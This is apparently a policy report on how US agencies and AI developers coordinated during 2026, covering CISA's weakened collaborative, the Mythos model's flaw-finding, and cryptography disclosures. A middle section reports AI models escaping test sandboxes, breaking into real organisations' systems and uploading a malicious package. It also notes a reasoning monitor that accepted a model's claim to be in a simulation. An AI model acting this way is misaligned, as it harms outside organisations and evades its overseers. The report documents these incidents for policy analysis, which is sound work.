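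Some of the delay comes from having so many agencies involved. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that the government's complicated set of cyber partnerships could confuse JCDC participants and hamper information sharing (Livesay, 2024, *Institute for Security and Technology offers steps to enhance CISA collaboration hub*). Sam Kinch, a former Homeland Security official who now works for a security company, wrote in CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration* that the department had often taken weeks or months to get companies' reports to partners such as the FBI and Cyber Command. His account suggests that a developer that reports a dangerous capability to CISA should check whether other agencies have received the report, because they may not hear about it the same day.

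In 2024, Congress considered a bill to make the JCDC more accountable. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Act would have required a charter, a 25-member advisory council drawn from participants, and measures of performance, according to FDD (2024). The performance measures would have been especially useful because the debate over how well the JCDC works still depends on anecdotes. CISA could have published, for example, how long it took to answer a tip.

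By mid-2025, some members were hearing nothing from the JCDC. An energy industry representative told Cybersecurity Dive that there had not been "a peep" from it for months. The industry had spent two years working with the JCDC on a plan to protect gas pipelines from foreign states, and no longer knew the status of the nearly finished project. The trouble had begun in late 2024, before the change of administration. Other channels were working better. The American Hospital Association said that the FBI was still sharing plenty of information, and a water industry representative thought that a monthly classified briefing was better than what the government had offered before.

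### Researchers who were afraid to help

Some contributors left because they feared that political opponents of CISA would target them too. The agency had passed reports of false claims about elections and Covid-19 to social media companies, and conservatives accused it of censorship. The JCDC was not involved in this work. But in December 2023 the founders of the CTI-League, a volunteer group that had mostly protected hospitals from hackers, received death threats after media reports linked them to CISA's alleged censorship. The group denies taking part.

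Members of the CTI-League told Politico that CISA offered them no support. An executive at another security company then scaled back a deal to share ransomware data with CISA, though the company kept sharing with other agencies. The executive said helping CISA was not worth risking people's careers, but that he or she might reconsider if the agency publicly stood up for researchers. Goldstein did not dispute that CISA had failed to contact the group. He noted that its work predated the JCDC and said he wanted researchers to be able to help without fearing for their safety.

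In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs suing CISA and other agencies over social media lacked standing. The political dispute continued, and in 2025 the critics took charge of the government. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that in April 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that effectively portrayed Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, as a threat to national security. Krebs had lost his job in 2020 after publicly affirming that the election was secure.

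Three companies that make election equipment confirmed that they had cut back on sharing sensitive information with CISA, according to ASIS International's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes*, which cites reporting by the news site Votebeat. Some worried that officials might expose weaknesses in their products or use those weaknesses against them. None would speak publicly, for fear of reprisals.

None of these companies and researchers described a case in which officials had used a JCDC report against its sender. Their fear still matters because the JCDC is voluntary and receives only the information people choose to share. The fear also spread easily from one part of CISA's work to another. A frontier developer whose chief executive has annoyed the White House over AI regulation could face the same problem, however carefully the JCDC's analysts handle its reports.

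### What CISA has lost

The JCDC's workforce shrank suddenly after CISA's contract with ICF, a technology firm, expired on 25 July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security had not renewed it in time. One insider told Cybersecurity Dive that the JCDC went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10, and a second confirmed that more than 100 had gone. Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, had insisted that her office approve nearly every contract, and more than a thousand similar requests were reportedly waiting.

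The JCDC had only a small federal staff, so contractors did much of its daily work. They wrote memos, arranged meetings and kept up relations with other agencies. Someone has to do this work between emergencies to keep the JCDC's contacts up to date. CISA could use emergency funding to keep the last 10 contractors for two weeks at a time, until the end of September. A spokesperson said the agency was reviewing its contracts to eliminate waste and taking steps to avoid any effect on operations, but CISA would not say what those steps were. In its report the following February, CSC 2.0 (2026) named lapsed contracts as one reason for strained trust between companies and the government.

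CISA as a whole had about 3,300 employees before the cuts. Nearly 1,000 had left or lost their jobs by August 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). One was David Stern, the driving force behind the ransomware warnings, which had been the JCDC's most measurable success. Many of the regional advisers who visited utilities and hospitals were also gone. A water industry representative told Cybersecurity Dive that utilities trained to call those advisers no longer knew whom to contact. In late August 2026, CISA stopped offering six types of free security assessment. The agency said the assessments duplicated other services, but it was also short of staff and money, McKay reports.

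CISA has also lost AI expertise. Its chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not appointed a successor by May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. CISA also did not get early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. An industry source told Axios that the agency still had experienced people, but that companies found it harder to know which of them to share intelligence with. The 2024 tabletop exercises were meant to solve that problem for AI developers.

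CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, says the agency can do the job. In June 2026 he told a conference that the president's new order on AI security gave CISA work in every major area, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He plans to hire more than 300 people for the most important posts. That would replace roughly a third of those who left, and the new employees would need time to learn the work and get to know the companies.

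The White House has proposed cutting CISA again. Its fiscal year 2027 budget would remove up to 766 full-time posts, according to Axios, more than twice the number Andersen wants to fill. Congress may not agree, since it reduced an earlier proposed cut from $495 million to about $300 million. It has funded the government only until 11 December 2026, when the 2015 Information Sharing Act is also due to expire. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, who previously worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, told McKay that hiring while planning deeper cuts was "deeply confused". James Lewis, who helped to shape American cyber policy before Trump, said that CISA had already stopped functioning.

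Lewis overstates the case, since CISA still issues orders to civilian agencies and wrote joint guidance on AI incidents in October. But nobody has published an independent measure of what it can still do. In August 2026 House Democrats asked GAO to study the effects of the cuts, and complained that little was known about how CISA had replaced the knowledge it lost. Some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness before the cuts, so it would be a mistake to blame the cuts for every failure.

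CISA's plans for recovery are at an early stage. In a four-year strategy published on 26 October 2026, it promises to modernise planning and exercises and to bring together the cyber defences of industry and of state and local governments. The agency will start reviewing its main services within 60 days and then take another 180 days to act on the results, according to *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026). A company that relies on one of those services may have to wait until mid-2027 to learn whether CISA intends to keep it.

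In November CISA also gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, the country's preparedness and the agency's own ability to respond, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An honest internal account of what CISA can and cannot do would be very useful in an emergency. Companies would need to know this too, because they might otherwise count on help that CISA can no longer give.

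The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. His first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026. The next, Michael LoSapio, heads information security at Palantir, a data and AI company that took part in the JCDC's first AI exercise. His confirmation hearing was scheduled for 19 November. A confirmed director could make promises to companies with more confidence than an acting one, but would still have to persuade the White House and Congress to fund them.

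### An alliance led by the operators

Some of the largest infrastructure companies have started to organise without waiting for CISA. In February 2026, a group that included JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Its main aim is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, according to *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026). Congress had given CISA's planning office responsibility for that planning five years earlier.

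These companies know the JCDC well. AT&T was one of its first nine members, and Green, who led the 2024 review, was a Mastercard executive. The companies' decision to build something else is therefore stronger evidence of lost confidence than an anonymous complaint, although members of the alliance can still work with CISA.

The alliance could be valuable in a capability emergency. If an AI model found flaws in the software that runs power stations and payment systems, the member companies would know which systems to repair first and what would happen if they turned one off. They could also agree on priorities in advance, and they would not lose staff because of a change of administration. But they could not order federal agencies to install a repair, which CISA did with Log4j, and they do not have the NSA's intelligence on foreign governments. Small organisations might also be left out,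 because they probably have nobody to send to planning meetings. Lewis described local water utilities with about 12 employees, one of whom looks after cybersecurity in their spare time.

### What the Pentagon dispute means for AI developers

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense began over contract terms that restricted the use of Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic wanted to keep the terms, but the department would not accept them. In February 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Such a designation can shut a supplier out of defence work.

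Anthropic went to court over two parallel designations that the government had issued under different laws. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

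The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the appeals court's majority accepted this. The argument has some force, because an AI developer, unlike a company that sells the army a lorry, may be able to change what its product does after the sale. A commander who relies on a model during an operation has good reason to worry about that, even if the developer is acting in good faith. Many people would also prefer elected officials, rather than company executives, to decide how the military may use a lawful tool.

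The Pentagon could have addressed much of this concern by buying a different model. Labelling the company a risk went further, and other developers could see that they might lose more than the contract if they openly refused the government's terms. The Brennan Center, which is critical of the administration, wrote that the dispute had put the industry on notice.

The dispute was about conditions of use, however. Nobody punished Anthropic for reporting a danger, so the case doesn't show that the government penalises candour in general. But developers have reason to worry that the government might apply the same reasoning to a warning. A company might tell CISA that its new model ignored instructions during a test, or that the company has had to restrict what the model will do. Even if CISA's analysts found the report useful, a Pentagon purchasing official could take it as evidence that the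 product is unreliable, or that its maker can limit it at will.

CISA has promised that joining the JCDC has no effect on federal contracts. But that promise covers participation, and CISA does not control what the Pentagon concludes from what a member reveals. The 2015 Information Sharing Act might not help much either, because its limits on regulators may not apply to purchasing decisions. A court might eventually side with a developer, but Anthropic waited about six months for its August ruling and then lost the other case.

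A developer also takes a risk by staying silent about a problem, because a competitor may describe it to the government first, and less sympathetically. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, apparently because another company had warned officials of a loophole in the models' safeguards.

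## How did government and AI developers coordinate during the capability jumps of 2026?

AI developers warned officials and other companies about sudden new dangers in 2026, despite the legal and political risks. In the spring Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and gave it to selected defenders. From July several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. By early December Anthropic and OpenAI had reported weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Officials and companies largely improvised each response, with a different group of people each time. Organisations included in a response gained time to prepare, while others got late or confusing information. The JCDC has no known role in any of these responses, though it may have been involved privately.

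### Mythos and the companies that got it first

Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview by February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the weeks before 7 April, the company used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos found nearly all of them without human guidance, and it also worked out how to exploit many.

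Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples of flaws that the software's maintainers have since fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

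Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that would use it for defence. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open source groups, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers had repaired Log4j.

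Many partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement, so they could start repairs before most attackers knew such a model existed. Anthropic also had to keep the unrepaired flaws secret. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but will let the company prove later what it knew in April.

It is less clear when the government learned of Mythos. Anthropic wrote in April that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what the model could do, but did not say when they began. Axios reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) led early calls with technology and cybersecurity leaders about Mythos and similar models. Some agencies had access to Mythos from the start, but CISA did not.

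CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, joined the early calls. One anonymous source told Axios that Andersen had little influence on the response, and another described his agency as "at the table, not in the game". Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cyber coordinator and later led the Cyber Threat Alliance, said on the record that CISA lacked the "bench strength" for its usual part in such discussions. The agency would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding.

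CISA's weak position mattered because it is the agency that usually warns power, water and healthcare organisations, which were not well represented among Project Glasswing's first partners. During the Log4j response, JCDC members had sent CISA their own early analyses, but with Mythos, CISA staff at first had to rely on other people's descriptions of what the model could do.

Anthropic began to fill this gap eight weeks later. On 2 June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It had worked on the expansion for several weeks with the first partners, the security industry, open source maintainers and the US government. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. This approach reaches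 a small water utility only indirectly, when a supplier fixes a product and the utility installs the fix.

By then the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That figure does not measure how many repairs users installed. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws. One cabinet department had spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4j, a single flaw. Few of the new flaws can be as widespread, but if each took even a small fraction of that effort, the total would overwhelm many organisations.

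The need for help was still growing in August, when more than 100 companies and organisations signed an open letter calling for a surge in cyber defence. They asked AI developers to provide money, training and access to models, as Otto reported in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026). By then the government had set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information on AI cyber threats, following Executive Order 14409 in June.

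Anthropic made the main decisions in the spring, including whether to release Mythos, who could use it and what security they needed. It picked companies with very many customers, as CISA had when it chose the JCDC's first members. At least six of the 11 launch partners had worked with the JCDC. This was fast, and a government committee probably could not have chosen much better in the time available. But it also meant a private company decided which defenders would get a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, and some of those companies may be less careful.

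Anthropic's two announcements and Axios' account do not mention the JCDC. It could still have been involved, because its members could have used its private channels to compare what Mythos was finding. However, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might be the ideal place for this work in the medium term. It would have had less reason to suggest this if it thought the JCDC could already do the work.

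### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic learned from this disclosure that it should check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened next:

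- On Thursday 23 July, staff began to review about 141,000 test runs. They found signs that models had reached the internet, and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day.
- On 24 July, they identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems.
- On Monday 27 July, they notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that had supplied the test environment.
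- On 30 July, Anthropic published its account.

Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins, and it was still trying to contact the third. CISA could have helped through the field staff and foreign contacts that deliver the JCDC's ransomware warnings. There is no public sign that Anthropic asked for this help or that CISA offered it.

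Anthropic also notified PyPI, a public software library to which one of the models had uploaded a malicious package. Anthropic did not list a government agency among those it told, though it may have briefed officials privately. CISA's rule requiring incident reports had not yet taken effect. An agency that learned of the break-ins from the public account would have started looking for other victims a week after Anthropic did.

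British officials learned of another case before the developer did. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5, a later model, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, whereas Anthropic's models had reached the internet because of a configuration error. Since either a government or a developer can discover such an incident first, each needs to warn the other.

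Anthropic's first search also missed a break-in from January. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In September Anthropic reported that it had notified everyone affected, and that METR would investigate with wide access to records and employees. This is a good argument for outside review, since Anthropic found the break-in only when it was preparing to share its records.

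The September report also corrected the July one. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After more tests, it concluded that the models had been biased in reasoning about the evidence and had acted recklessly. Anthropic said the first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Early disclosure was probably right for the victims, who needed to know about the break-in before anyone could explain the model's behaviour. CISA's AI playbook accepts incomplete reports for a similar reason.

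Anthropic decided on its own to pause outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal tests. It also stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Before outside testing resumed, it asked partners to verify that each test environment was sealed, tell the model what it could and could not touch, and monitor it in real time. Anthropic could take these steps alone, but antitrust law made it legally risky to agree with OpenAI and Google to pause together. In August, Anthropic called for the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

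CISA, the NSA and NIST published their guidance on control incidents in mid-October, about 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Johnson reported that the agencies wanted companies to adopt policies on when to shut down a model or test. Senior executives would have to hear about the risks before deciding whether to pause or restart a project. The agencies also urged developers to bring in independent auditors and not to rely only on other AI systems to restrain the models in a test.

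Anthropic's own research supports the advice about monitoring. The company tested a new type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that this monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that the model was in a simulation. Other new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But METR's president told Congress in October that AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems for monitoring, because there were too many records for people to read.

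The guidance was useful but came late, after developers had disclosed incidents, changed their tests and in some cases restarted them. Google and Meta had also reported break-ins, and Johnson wrote that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer. No one has published a count that combines the companies' records, so it is impossible to say whether the known cases were most of the incidents or a small part of them.

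Critics also asked why developers relied on small research groups such as METR instead of established incident response firms. METR knows how to test a model, which most of those firms do not. But a firm such as CrowdStrike has much more experience finding an intruder's traces in a victim's network, and the JCDC already includes such firms. CISA's role in the guidance is public, but any role the JCDC played in the response is not.

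### The lattice results that Anthropic published

AI's progress in cryptography, the mathematics used to keep data private and prove who sent it, was public well before the winter. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. It also described a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use at the time.

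Anthropic's next results concerned lattice cryptography, a leading type of cryptography designed to withstand future quantum computers. On 16 November Anthropic shared them with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. It also told the US government about the results before publishing them on 30 November.

CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The most important result was a new quantum attack on some problems that use structured lattices. Several of the new US standards rely on these lattices, whose regular patterns make them efficient but may also help an attacker.

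The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time. If *n* is the size of each structured part and the number of parts stays fixed, the time grows as *n* raised to a power that itself grows with the logarithm of *n*. Security therefore improves much more slowly with larger parts than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two standards that CIRG considered, keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding more parts. The group estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break their smallest versions. Older attacks would need less work, but are still far from feasible.

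Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with an ordinary computer, and no better quantum attack on systems with unstructured lattices. Some of its results strengthened the case for unstructured systems. CIRG recommended that organisations continue their move to post-quantum cryptography, use the highest security level each application can support and design systems that let them replace one method quickly. It expected the attack to improve and wanted standards bodies to approve more alternatives. It also urged AI developers to tell cryptographers which attacks they had tried without success, since a system that survives a serious attempt deserves more trust.

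On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

This was the best-organised disclosure of the year. Outside experts had two weeks to study the work, and their conclusions were public the day the results appeared. Even so, Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reported a backlash from security experts, who pointed out that useful quantum computers were still years away. Anthropic had written that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems, but it is hard to publish an attack on future encryption without alarming people about the encryption they use now.

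The results were also relatively safe to publish because nobody could use them to break into anything. Neither Anthropic nor CIRG mentioned the JCDC, and there was little for its incident responders to do.

### The weaknesses that officials would not describe

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers appeared, ONCD, NSA, and CISA warned that American AI companies had made separate discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the methods affected. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent advances in AI did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

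The same day, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed a faster move, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave more background in a joint statement on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. They promptly told the US government and then consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates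 of discovery.

Because of that last decision, outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before it warned anyone, or whether one company reported before the other. The statement also refers only to "the US government", so it is not clear which agency received the first report. CISA signed the public warning, but the JCDC had no known role in the events before it.

There is a strong case for keeping the details secret. With Log4j, attackers already knew about the flaw, and a repair was available the next day. In this case, replacement methods exist, but installing them across the internet takes years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, don't plan to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, though they plan to move critical systems earlier. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Publishing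 the method could help them read it sooner.

Secrecy also caused confusion, partly because the warning came so soon after the lattice papers. On 2 December, Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's published work. The clearest answer came the next day from Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the published research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

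The American agencies had not settled on one tone. The NSA's own announcement, covered by Reuters in The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), was more alarming than the joint statement the agency had also signed. The two could be consistent, since a threat can be significant over several years without being immediate, but a hospital's IT manager who read both would not know how urgently to respond. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though businesses should still move quickly to new methods.

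*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) gives the best account of the harm caused by official silence. NIST's statement named no affected method and did not seem to address the secret discoveries. As Soghoian understood it, the people who knew the details had promised not to reveal them. Well-known experts offered guesses about which methods were weak, but no official confirmed any of them. Soghoian worried most that frightened organisations would rush to replace their encryption and accidentally take down important systems.

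He also asked whether the NSA had already known of the weaknesses and kept them secret for its own use. He had no evidence of this, and acknowledged that only people with access to classified information could say. But the question is reasonable, because the NSA's job includes breaking other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, and a developer that reports a weakness to it has to trust it to put defence first.

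The government and the companies coordinated their messages better by the end of the week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings had rattled markets before both issued statements to calm fears on 5 December, three days after the first warning. An agreed public explanation on 2 December could have distinguished the secret weaknesses from the lattice papers without revealing more about the mathematics.

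Officials may have been deciding which models could be released, as well as what to tell the public. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Constantin (2026), summarising that report in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, wrote that AI companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

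These claims rest on one news organisation's reporting, and the companies' joint statement the day before did not mention any rejected models. If the claims are true, then by the end of 2026 officials and developers had a working way to delay dangerous models, which the JCDC has never had. Outsiders do not know what standard the NSA applied or how a company could challenge its decision. Antitrust law is less of an obstacle when the government deals with each developer separately, but a developer might still suspect that a rival was getting easier treatment.

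### What improvisation achieved and what it cost

The table compares the responses. It separates the published lattice results from the undisclosed weaknesses because the companies and officials handled them very differently.

| | Mythos | Break-ins during tests | Published lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew first | Anthropic | Usually the developer, sometimes months after the event | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
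| Whom they told, and when | Partners, several weeks before 7 April; US officials, on an unknown date | Anthropic told the first three victims on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents | CIRG members on 16 November; the US government before 30 November | The US government, on an unpublished date |
| Who received access | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more from June; CISA not at first | METR, to Anthropic's records and staff | Everyone, from 30 November | A restricted group; Britain learned of the discovery through classified channels |
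| Who decided | Anthropic, which worked with the government on the June expansion | Each developer | Anthropic | The two companies, in close consultation with the government |
| What they did | Searched for flaws and repaired software | Notified victims, paused tests and tightened controls; agencies issued guidance in October | Published the results with an expert assessment | Warned the public and urged a faster move to new encryption |
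| CISA and the JCDC | CISA joined calls; no known JCDC part | CISA helped write the guidance; no known JCDC part | No known part for either | CISA signed the warning; no known JCDC part |

Developers improvised, and they could act quickly when they knew whom to contact. Anthropic gave major software makers access to Mythos before announcing the model, and it found expert readers for its lattice papers within days of asking. Nobody had to wait for Congress to amend the 2015 Information Sharing Act. OpenAI's public disclosure also led Anthropic, its competitor, to find break-ins that it might otherwise have missed for much longer.

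All of this involved software flaws, intrusions or weak encryption, which companies have been reporting to each other and to governments for decades. Developers therefore had established practices to follow even where the law was uncertain. They would have had far fewer such practices to follow if a model had shown a dangerous ability in biology.

Government and AI developers had to work out whom to go through each time. ONCD led the calls about Mythos, Anthropic contacted the break-in victims itself, and the encryption warning came mainly through the NSA. Some variation makes sense, because a cryptographer can do little to help a company remove an intruder. The JCDC also varies its participants, but it already knows whom to call. An AI developer with fewer government contacts than Anthropic or OpenAI might have lost days looking for the right official.

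Organisations with few connections fared worst. Water and power companies were poorly represented in Project Glasswing for its first eight weeks, and the victims of the test break-ins did not know about them until a developer called. In December, most organisations had to plan an expensive change to their encryption without knowing which part of it was weak. Large technology companies had much better information. Cloudflare's chief executive, for instance, said his company had received a briefing on the secret weaknesses.

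These events will also be hard to learn from. The public does not know when officials first heard about Mythos or the encryption weaknesses, so it cannot measure how quickly the government acted. The Cyber Safety Review Board could have asked the participants, as it did after Log4j, but the board no longer exists.

The same lack of records makes it difficult to judge the JCDC's role. Many of the companies in these events are members, so they may have exchanged information through it privately. But CISA publicised the JCDC's work on Log4j within a day. If the JCDC did important work in 2026, neither CISA nor the developers mentioned it in their main public accounts.

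## Which government bodies now coordinate with AI developers?

By December 2026 an AI developer could report worrying news to several federal offices, most of them new or with new duties. The NSA decides which models are so good at hacking that they need special handling. A clearinghouse called Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws and tries to get them fixed. A centre in the Commerce Department tests models, and a White House task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with the industry. A planned centre for sharing information about AI threats has apparently not opened. Officially, developers take part in all of this voluntarily. Most of the work concerns cyberattacks, and the government has not publicly put anyone in charge of a capability emergency as a whole.

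### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" of AI companies, and nearly all of its deadlines apply to government agencies.

The first deadlines cover defence and repair. Agencies had 30 days to prioritise protecting military, classified and civilian government systems. CISA also had to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. Project Glasswing's first round had largely left out such organisations. The Treasury secretary also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with voluntary help from AI companies and infrastructure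 operators.

Section 3 of the order deals with the models themselves. It creates a category called the "covered frontier model", for models whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test for this. The NSA's director has the final say, after consulting CISA and several White House officials. The three agencies also had to design a framework that a developer could choose to use as follows:

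1. While the model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it counts as covered.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the model during this time.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, so that the partners can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

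The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before any public release. If the framework had existed in the spring, officials could have tried Mythos before the first Project Glasswing companies did. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply with the framework. The order also doesn't require the developer to wait for the government's approval.

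The section's final clause bars using the section to create a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only section 3, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* pointed out that neither the order nor its companion memorandum on national security, NSPM-11, mentioned export controls, but within weeks export controls were a big part of the same debate. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic in effect forced the company to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos offline, until the administration relaxed the order weeks later. A developer could therefore cooperate fully with the voluntary framework and still receive a compulsory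 order from another department.

The clearinghouse was running by mid-July, but because the test is classified, outsiders have little way of knowing whether the agencies met the August deadline or which models have passed the threshold. If the December news reports that officials rejected or pulled back unreleased models are right, a stricter review than the one in the order was in use by then.

CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the test, was also poorly equipped to help with it. The administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The NSA can probably measure a model's hacking ability without CISA. But CISA knows more about which utilities and hospitals a new capability would put at risk, and that should affect who gets early access.

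### How a flaw moves through Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). That was 12 days after the order's deadline, though officials said the clearinghouse was already operating. Treasury manages it, and CISA, the Pentagon, open source groups, infrastructure operators and other companies contribute, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle uses the government's existing powers and resources, so it gives the government no new authority over companies.

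Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in a free program for compressing files. Thousands of hospitals have the program inside other products, and most don't know it. The developer can report the flaw through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, an online system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute's CERT Coordination Center has spent decades passing reports from people who find flaws to people who can fix them. Under Gold Eagle, officials also planned to search for flaws themselves with AI models, including Mythos.

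Next, someone has to establish that the flaw is real and new. If four companies have searched the compression program with similar models, VINCE may receive four reports of the same flaw, along with some false alarms. Automated tools and AI analyse the reports and rank them by importance, and the centre's staff then decide whether to coordinate a disclosure. Validating each flaw once and telling everyone else to stop looking for it could save a lot of effort.

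A team of engineers from industry and government then works on the repair, a senior White House official told The Record. The official said the team tries to fix flaws in a way that reduces the risk to companies that have to install the fix. A hasty update could, for example, stop a hospital's scanner from working. The volunteers who maintain the compression program would still normally publish the new version themselves.

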